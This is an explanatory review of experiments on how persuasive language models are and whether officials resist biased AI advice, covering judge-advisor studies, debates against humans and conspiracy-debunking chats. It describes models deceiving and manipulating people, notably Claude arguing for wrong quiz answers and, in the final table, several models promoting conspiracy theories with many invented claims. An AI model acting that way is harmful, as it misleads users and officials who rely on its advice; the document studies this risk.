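# How persuasive AI is, and whether expert officials resist it

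## What do experiments on persuasion and advice measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe when they use them to look things up, draft documents or ask for advice. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have measured this influence in experiments, mostly with members of the public who are paid to take part online. Expert officials, the people in government whose job is to analyse, advise or decide, are a different group, and their mistakes can do much more harm.

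Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry has to judge how likely a ceasefire is to collapse within three months. Her own estimate is 40%. She then consults a model that is biased towards predicting collapse, perhaps because of its training or because somebody tampered with it. Two kinds of experiment help to estimate how far her judgment will move. One measures people's opinions before and after an argument, and the other measures their estimates before and after advice.

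### Persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used what is now the common design. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0 to 100 scale. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average opinion after the conversation and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Researchers usually report it in percentage points.

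The control group matters because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and just thinking about an issue for ten minutes can change their view. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group talk with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. Both they and the people who met an AI persuader therefore chatted with a machine, and only the argument differed. A computer assigned people at random. The statistical analysis also adjusted for the issue and each person's starting opinion, so it in effect compared people who had started with similar opinions.

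An average effect of ten points may mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a fifth of the group moved fifty and the rest didn't move. The average also depends on who is counted, because people who already agree have little room to move. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. The second figure is more relevant to attempts to change an official's mind. Format matters too, since a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

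Persuasion experiments measure how much people change their opinions, but usually not whether they were right to, because most policy questions have no known correct answer. People who change their opinions may also not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to change people's minds and to get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. If the same holds in a ministry, a shift in an analyst's stated view would be a poor guide to what she then recommends.

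### Judge-advisor experiments

The other family is older than today's chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the measurement of reliance on AI partly to research on advice between people. In that research one person, the "judge", has the final say, and another, the "advisor", offers an opinion. The judge first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. The advice is often a bare number with no argument attached. From the three numbers researchers compute the weight on advice:

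weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst starts at 40%, the model advises 70%, and she ends at 49%, she has moved 9 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

The ratio is hard to interpret when the advice is close to the first estimate or when the judge moves away from the advice. Had the advice been 42% and her final estimate 46%, the weight would be 3, although she moved only six points. Had she reacted against advice of 70% and dropped to 34%, it would be −0.2. Researchers therefore exclude or adjust such values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting, takes a typical approach. It leaves out cases where the advice and first estimate were less than five units apart, then sets ratios below 0 to 0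 and ratios above 1 to 1. As a result, a judge who moved away from the advice is recorded as having ignored it. The average weights after these adjustments were 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

The average weight people give advice can also hide differences in how they respond to it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and separated three responses: declining the advice, adopting it fully, and compromising. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare. An average weight of 0.3 across a department could mean that every analyst moves her estimate a little toward the model's, or that most ignore the model and a few copy it, which is worse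 if one of those few writes the briefing.

### How much weight should advice get?

People usually give advice less weight than would make their estimates most accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual weight on human advice at 0.30 to 0.35, compared with a benchmark of 0.5 for advice from a single person picked at random.

The benchmark comes from the way errors cancel. Say the true chance of collapse is 55%. The analyst's 40% and the model's 70% each miss by 15 points, in opposite directions, and their average is exactly right. When two estimates err on the same side, the average misses by the mean of the two misses, so somebody who cannot tell which estimate is better loses nothing by averaging. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the general case. They assumed that the two estimates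 are independent and scatter around the truth without leaning to either side. Write J for the judge's error variance (the average squared miss) and A for the adviser's. The best weight on advice is then

J ÷ (J + A)

With equal variances this gives 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, it gives 0.75.

The same mathematics shows that moderately underusing advice loses little accuracy. When two estimates are equally good, averaging them halves the judge's error variance. Giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces the variance to 0.58 of its original value (0.7² + 0.3²), so she still gets most of the benefit, but she is weighting the advice as if the adviser's error variance were about 2.3 times her own. Research that Logg and colleagues review attributes this underuse to egocentrism and overconfidence.

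All this assumes an honest adviser, but the analyst's model is biased. Bednarik and Schultze left bias out for simplicity, but it is easy to add. If the advice is off by a constant amount b on top of its random error, the best weight becomes J ÷ (J + A + b²). When the bias and both parties' typical random errors are the same size, the best weight is one third, which is roughly what people give advice anyway. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, makes a similar point: laboratory participants would earn more if they took more advice, but they also have to live in a world where too much trust can end very badly.

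People's usual tendency to discount advice looks more reasonable when advisers can mislead, but it reduces the influence of good and biased advice alike. An analyst who starts at 40% and gives all advice a weight of 0.3 still moves 9 points towards a model's biased answer of 70%, and would move 15 points if the model answered 90%.

### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Three terms describe how people treat machine advice, and researchers measure them in different ways. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Several experiments measure it by whether people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

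Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) defines it as a tendency to avoid an algorithm's recommendation in favour of human judgment even when the algorithm performs better. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. As Logg and colleagues point out, that paper found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the control conditions, people chose the algorithm more often than their own forecast or another person's, so the paper does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers often cite it as proof that they do. Seeing an algorithm's mistakes does not always produce aversion, either. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tried to produce it by showing participants that an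 algorithm was good but imperfect, and failed in two preregistered studies.

Logg and colleagues coined the phrase "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people give identical advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In one of their experiments, the label alone raised the average weight from 0.30 to 0.45. Appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, whatever its accuracy. A weight of 0.45 is below 0.5, so a person can show appreciation and still underuse the advice. Whether people favor the algorithm seems to vary with the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies built on the idea that people's reactions depend on how capable they think the AI is and whether the decision seems to need personal treatment.

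### Low reliance is not discernment

The quality one would most want in an official is discernment, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. None of these terms captures it. Suppose two analysts each answer 100 yes-or-no questions on which their own first answer differs from the model's. The model is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Analyst A is wary and follows the model 30% of the time, whatever it advises. Analyst B follows it far more often but checks its advice.

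| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80)** | Correct reliance: A 24, B 72 | Under-reliance: A 56, B 8 |
| **Advice is wrong (20)** | Over-reliance: A 6, B 4 | Correct self-reliance: A 14, B 16 |

Analyst A accepts wrong advice more often than Analyst B and ends up with 38 right answers to B's 88, although A is harder to sway by any simple count, taking 30 recommendations to B's 76. A follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, 30%, which means that A does not distinguish between them.

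The example counts only questions on which the first answers differed, because agreement from an analyst who already held the model's view is not evidence of the model's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. It criticised measures that count only how often people agree with a machine or switch to its answer, for the same reason and because they ignore whether the machine was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme, which sorts cases by the person's first answer, whether the advice was correct and whether the person then switched. This sorting requires a recorded first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected.

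Real participants fall between the two analysts. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) asked people how many faces they could see in photographs of crowds and offered them advice, supposedly from an algorithm or from 5,000 other people. In one experiment, half of the advice was correct and half was double the true number. People gave the bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when they thought it came from other people and by a little over 0.14 when they thought it came from an algorithm. These reductions show some discernment, but they are small for advice that was off by 100%. The same participants gave the algorithm more weight overall, even though they penalized its errors more. This discernment may disappear in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found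 a model that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

### The missing experiment

Neither design involves a serving official making a real decision with a persuasive adviser. The persuasion studies include such an adviser, but their participants are online volunteers with no responsibility for the policy under discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas an official who opens a chatbot knows it is a machine and may have used it for months. The researchers also caution that people who would not choose to join such conversations may respond differently.

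Judge-advisor studies resemble real decisions more than persuasion experiments do, but they involve less persuasion, because the advice is a number on a screen and participants can't get their objections answered. Their participants are no more like officials than those in persuasion experiments. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and in nearly half, the task was unrelated to any expertise they had.

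Some recent work combines the two designs. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants faced decision problems from 30 areas of economics and neighbouring fields. They formed an initial preference, talked to a model and then decided. The model tended to support the participant's initial preference, whereas the analyst's model favours an answer regardless of the analyst's view, on a question whose answer nobody will know for three months.

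## Are language models more persuasive than people in debate?

Lobbyists, foreign diplomats and colleagues from rival departments already try to change officials' minds. A biased model is more worrying if it persuades better than these people do. Researchers have compared models with human persuaders ranging from online participants, who had four minutes to write an opening argument, to world champion debaters, who had weeks to prepare.

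### GPT-4 against online participants

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States held short written debates, either with each other or with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

Participants first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Every five minutes a computer assigned an opponent to each participant who had finished the survey. It gave each pair a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and chose at random who would argue which side. In the first minute, before they knew their side, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's argument and three to conclude. Afterwards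 they rated their agreement again, guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and were told which it was.

In half of the debates, the opponent, whether a person or GPT-4, could see the participant's survey answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to use those answers to choose arguments likely to persuade that participant.

An opponent counted as persuasive if the participant moved towards the opponent's view after spending ten minutes arguing the other side. No judge declared a winner. Persuading someone in this setting is hard, since with three of the four kinds of opponent, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4 with personal data was the exception, so part of its advantage was that participants didn't make this shift.

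### What the 64.4% means

When GPT-4 had personal data, it raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had none. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 26.0% to 160.7%.

Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. To see where the number comes from, pick any point on the agreement scale and pair a random participant who debated GPT-4 with a random one who debated a human. If only one of them finishes above that point, the odds that it is the one who debated GPT-4 are 1.812 to 1. The probability is therefore

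1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 0.644

The same calculation turns the confidence interval into a range of 55.8% to 72.3%.

The 64% figure leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale. Suppose that 40% of the people who debate a human finish above the middle of the scale. Their odds are 0.67, and multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, or 55%, for those who debate GPT-4. In 100 random pairs, there would be 33 in which only GPT-4's participant finished above the middle, 18 in which only the human's participant did, and 49 ties. GPT-4 would therefore come out ahead in 64% of the untied pairs but only a third of all pairs.

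Press reports left out this condition. The technology news site eWeek reported in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* that GPT-4 had outperformed its human opponents in 64% of debates and was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. The second claim confuses odds with probability. In the example above, an 81% increase in the odds raises the probability from 40% to 55%, an increase of 37%.

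### Personal data and strong opinions

Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 21.9%, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%, which is compatible with a sizeable advantage, no advantage, or a small disadvantage. Human opponents who received personal data did no better than those who didn't, although they had to read and use it within the same few minutes.

The researchers also sorted their 30 topics by how strongly people tend to feel about them. Twenty people rated each candidate topic, and the average distance of their ratings from "neutral" gave its strength, according to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment. Whether to keep the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, the use of animals in research was medium, and race in college admissions was high.

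On high-strength topics, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds by 64.2%, but the interval was −14.7% to 216.1%. With only 50 debates for each kind of opponent at each level of strength, the experiment could not show whether strong opinions make people harder to persuade. Topics were also sorted by other people's ratings, so a participant could feel much more or less strongly about the penny or admissions than the ratings suggested.

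Topic selection matters more for officials. The researchers wanted questions that anyone could argue about immediately, so they excluded any that were technical, specific or dependent on evidence. For example, they rejected the question of whether America's energy infrastructure can cope with rising temperatures, which is the kind of question a civil servant might ask a model.

GPT-4 with personal data kept its advantage when the researchers looked only at human opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion, though the estimate became very imprecise. They ran this check because the human opponents may have argued badly when they had to defend views they didn't hold. The length of the texts doesn't explain the advantage either, because GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences per stage and the human opponents wrote more.

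### Persuaders with money at stake

Participants in those debates earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides for success. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct ones. A fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

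Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. These rates overstate persuasion, since many people would have picked the same answer anyway. A better measure compares quiz takers' accuracy with that of people working alone.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% correct | 70.2% correct |
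| Human | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as human persuaders did. Quiz takers still got more than half of these questions right. They knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on.

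The human persuaders were paid but did not work very hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In one chat about which country lies southeast of Australia, the human persuader argued only that "new Zealand sounds better" and, when the quiz taker asked how confident they were, answered "very". On the same question, Claude placed New Zealand across the Tasman Sea and explained that Tasmania is part of Australia. This result shows that a model is more persuasive than an ordinary person with a small bonus, but it is little evidence of how a model would compare with a lobbyist whose career depends on the outcome.

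Quiz takers also had little reason to resist. Questions such as where New Zealand is had no bearing on their reputation or identity, and there was no penalty for changing an answer. A follow-up experiment using DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, moved closer to contested topics. It replaced the forecasting questions with questions about personal finance and conspiracies, some of them real. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was 17.5 points lower when DeepSeek argued for wrong answers and 8.3 points higher when it argued for right ones.

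The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, on the question types that the two experiments shared. DeepSeek was better at deceiving quiz takers, who followed it to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. It had no clear advantage overall or when arguing for the truth. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

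### Political consultants

Professional political consultants are tougher rivals, and party politics is a harder subject than trivia. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight American consultants and GPT-4 to write messages of just under 200 words for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, each read one message per issue and then gave their views. A control group gave its views without reading any messages.

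GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. Its lead was larger on messages associated with the political right: 4.1 points on rigged elections, 3.4 on deportations and 6.3 on vaccine mandates. On messages associated with the left, its lead was never larger than 1.5 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

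All eight consultants were Democrats, which probably explains much of this divide. They did about as well as GPT-4 when they wrote what they believed, and worse than GPT-4 when they had to argue for the other party. The researchers checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-wing messages and found them about as long as the left-wing ones, but length is a poor measure of effort. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 matched experts who believed their own arguments. GPT-4 can also argue equally fluently for either side, which is an advantage in practice.

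The sample of human work was only 18 messages, three for each side of each issue. Consultants normally work in teams, sometimes for weeks, and are more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of this length.

The experiment also tested whether GPT-4 becomes more persuasive by posing as a member of the reader's party. The researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican without naming a party. Overall, readers found messages in their own party's voice no more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice or messages GPT-4 wrote without a role. Participants guessed the intended party correctly only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may have imitated the parties poorly. This tailoring had much less effect than personal data did in the debates of Salvi and colleagues.

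### How close the contest was before 2026

Earlier results seemed to show that language models and people did about equally well. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The ratings measure which side the audience thought argued better, not necessarily which side changed more minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. Its results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

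### Champions, canvassers and newer models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released by Hackenburg and colleagues in June 2026, tested newer models against the strongest human persuaders so far. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten positions on UK policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The opinion ratings and the control group's non-political chat followed the design described earlier.

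For the human side, the researchers first recruited 132 randomly chosen online workers, who earned £12 an hour and could win £10 for finishing in the top tenth. They also ran a four-round tournament over three weeks to find unusually persuasive people. The 1,154 workers who competed held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of listeners, and those who changed opinions most went through to the next round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part.

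The next group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions the experiment would use, picking those they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations each. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations with members of the public.

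The four best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
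| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as random workers did, so skill clearly helped, but the AI was still substantially more persuasive than every group. Professional canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament, so long experience in one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another.

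The last row of the table shows a second attempt by 43 of the debaters, who first spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then wrote longer messages with 54% more factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI led them by 4.1 points in the same round of the experiment, compared with a lead of 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters, measured the same way.

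Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. The researchers adjusted extreme scores towards the group average, because a few lucky conversations can make anyone look unusually persuasive. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would produce if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

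### Speed and length

One objection to this comparison is that the AI could write faster. It produced an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300. The rules widened this gap by preventing the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, as a lobbyist could, or typing while they waited for a reply.

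Hackenburg and colleagues tested the objection by having some listeners talk to a slowed-down AI that wrote messages of about 55 words and took about 92 seconds over each. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI still wrote somewhat more in total than the debaters, since its conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average and theirs lasted 4.7.

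The researchers argue that speed makes the AI more persuasive by letting it fit more information into a conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Slowing the AI lowered listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well they felt understood by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness.

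This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers randomly varied speed and length, and the number of claims fell as a result, so the experiment cannot show whether the claims themselves persuaded listeners or whether, for instance, listeners took a long, instant answer as a sign of competence. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people partly through words of extreme confidence such as "completely" and "definitely". The newer models used fewer of these words than their human rivals and still won, which counts against that explanation.

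The older results mostly fit the same pattern. Claude wrote five times as much as its opponents in the quiz and beat them. GPT-4 wrote about as much as the consultants and was about as persuasive when the consultants believed in their messages. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote less than its opponents and had a clear advantage only when it received personal data. That advantage suggests that choosing the right argument for a listener can also help, even in one or two sentences. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the tailored and untailored arguments, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues with different people.

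It makes little difference to an official whether the AI's advantage is fair, because the model she uses won't be slowed to human typing speed, and she may value it precisely for its long, immediate answers. But the slowed-down test suggests that a model's advantage depends on how much of its output people read. If an analyst asks for only three sentences, the model may be no more persuasive than a champion debater, though that is still very persuasive.

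### Text, payment and weak opinions

All of these contests took place in writing. People may persuade better in person, where they can use their voice, standing and rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent studies that found only small gains from using video instead of text for political messages, but these studies do not cover a negotiation or a meeting in a minister's office. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention. Ten or fifteen minutes of typed argument tests little of that. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, whereas officials get much of their advice from colleagues whose judgment they have known for years.

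Another worry is that paid participants have no stake in the matter and may report a change of opinion out of politeness or boredom. Politeness should have helped the human persuaders just as much, because listeners were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI's effect was also still detectable five to ten months later, though far smaller, which is hard to explain if people had only been humouring the researchers. Payment does matter, though, because it keeps people in a conversation they might otherwise leave after a minute.

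The fourth experiment measured persuasion by how much money people donated. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were very low, but people were giving up real money.

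The AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The debaters chose these positions for how well they could argue them, so they may have been easier to move people on than most. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. These listeners did not necessarily hold firm views, since someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the scale counts as a convert.

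The AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The better-informed listeners were still members of the public, and an official who has worked on an issue for ten years would know far more than almost any of them.

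## Can a model talk people out of a conspiracy theory?

An official who has worked on an issue for ten years usually has firm views about it, while most of the listeners in the contests between AI and human persuaders probably had weaker views on their topics. People who believe in conspiracy theories are more like the official in this one respect, because they hold their view firmly. They often have a lot of information about the subject, though much of it is wrong.

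A conspiracy theory explains events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Psychologists long treated belief in such theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. According to popular explanations, people adopt these theories to meet a psychological need, such as feeling in control, secure or different from the crowd. If so, believers will find reasons to ignore facts that threaten the theory, and a chatbot with good arguments should hardly persuade them.

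Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed for the simpler reason that they didn't address the particular evidence each believer found convincing. Two people may both believe that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, one because of the way a building fell and the other because of suspicious share trades. A leaflet that addresses only the building won't answer the person concerned about the trades. Sceptics who argue in person often lose because a committed believer knows more of the details. A language model can draw on those details and answer whatever evidence the believer brings up.

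### How the 2024 experiments worked

Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. Because people chose their own theory, the experiment tested each of them on something they believed.

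A computer then assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model. The model received their description, evidence and rating, with an instruction to talk them out of the belief. Each conversation had three rounds of messages and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% chatted with the model about American health care, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again, and those in the first of the two experiments also rated it after ten days and after two months.

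The published data contained errors. When the journal *Science* issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern* in 2026, Phelan explained that the screening rules in the paper didn't match those in the analysis code, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the dataset. Costello and colleagues posted a corrected archive that September. It covers 2,044 believers with complete data, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The researchers report that the corrected results match the old ones in direction, significance and substantive size, so the original figures remain a fair guide. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

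### How far belief fell

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who discussed their theory than among those who made small talk. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Among people who discussed their theory, belief fell by 21% of its starting level in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups.

These figures imply that the average believer in the first experiment started at about 82 and finished at about 65. That is a big change for eight minutes of typing, but somebody at 65 still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. Of those who argued with the model, 27.4% dropped below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

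Average belief was almost the same two months later as straight after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't return for the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The drop in belief also extended to theories that participants had not discussed. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after their conversations. Confidence in the theories they initially believed fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. Two months later, the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points. In the second experiment, people who had argued with the model said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with people who believed it.

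A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a representative set of conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not measurably reduce belief in these real conspiracies. Although this group was tiny, the difference from the model's effect on false theories was statistically significant, which suggests that the model did not just argue people out of whatever they believed.

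### The facts or the messenger

These conversations combined evidence, politeness, personal attention and the authority of a clever machine, and any of them might have produced the effect. The same three researchers tried to separate them in *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, each with some feature changed. The effect persisted through most of the changes. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) covered Rand's account of a similar test, in which a model that gave only facts, without pleasantries, worked just as well.

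*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, so that perception may even make them less persuasive. How people see the model can still matter, however. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less likely to call a model persuasive when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

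Other experiments compared conversations with a model to simply telling people they are wrong. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Talking to the model reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply being told the claims were incorrect. Arguments tailored to a participant's values did no better than arguments tailored to the information behind the belief. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues made a similar comparison among 1,224 believers, some of whom were told only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

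The effect is weaker when the facts are new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the two 2024 experiments. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) presents the approach as a way to counter such theories before they become entrenched.

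### When the model argues for the theory

In all these experiments, the model argued for the side the facts supported. An analyst with a biased adviser has to worry about the opposite case, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75, then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have confounded the comparison.

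The model had permission to invent evidence in every version except the truthful one. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated clearly false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
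| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

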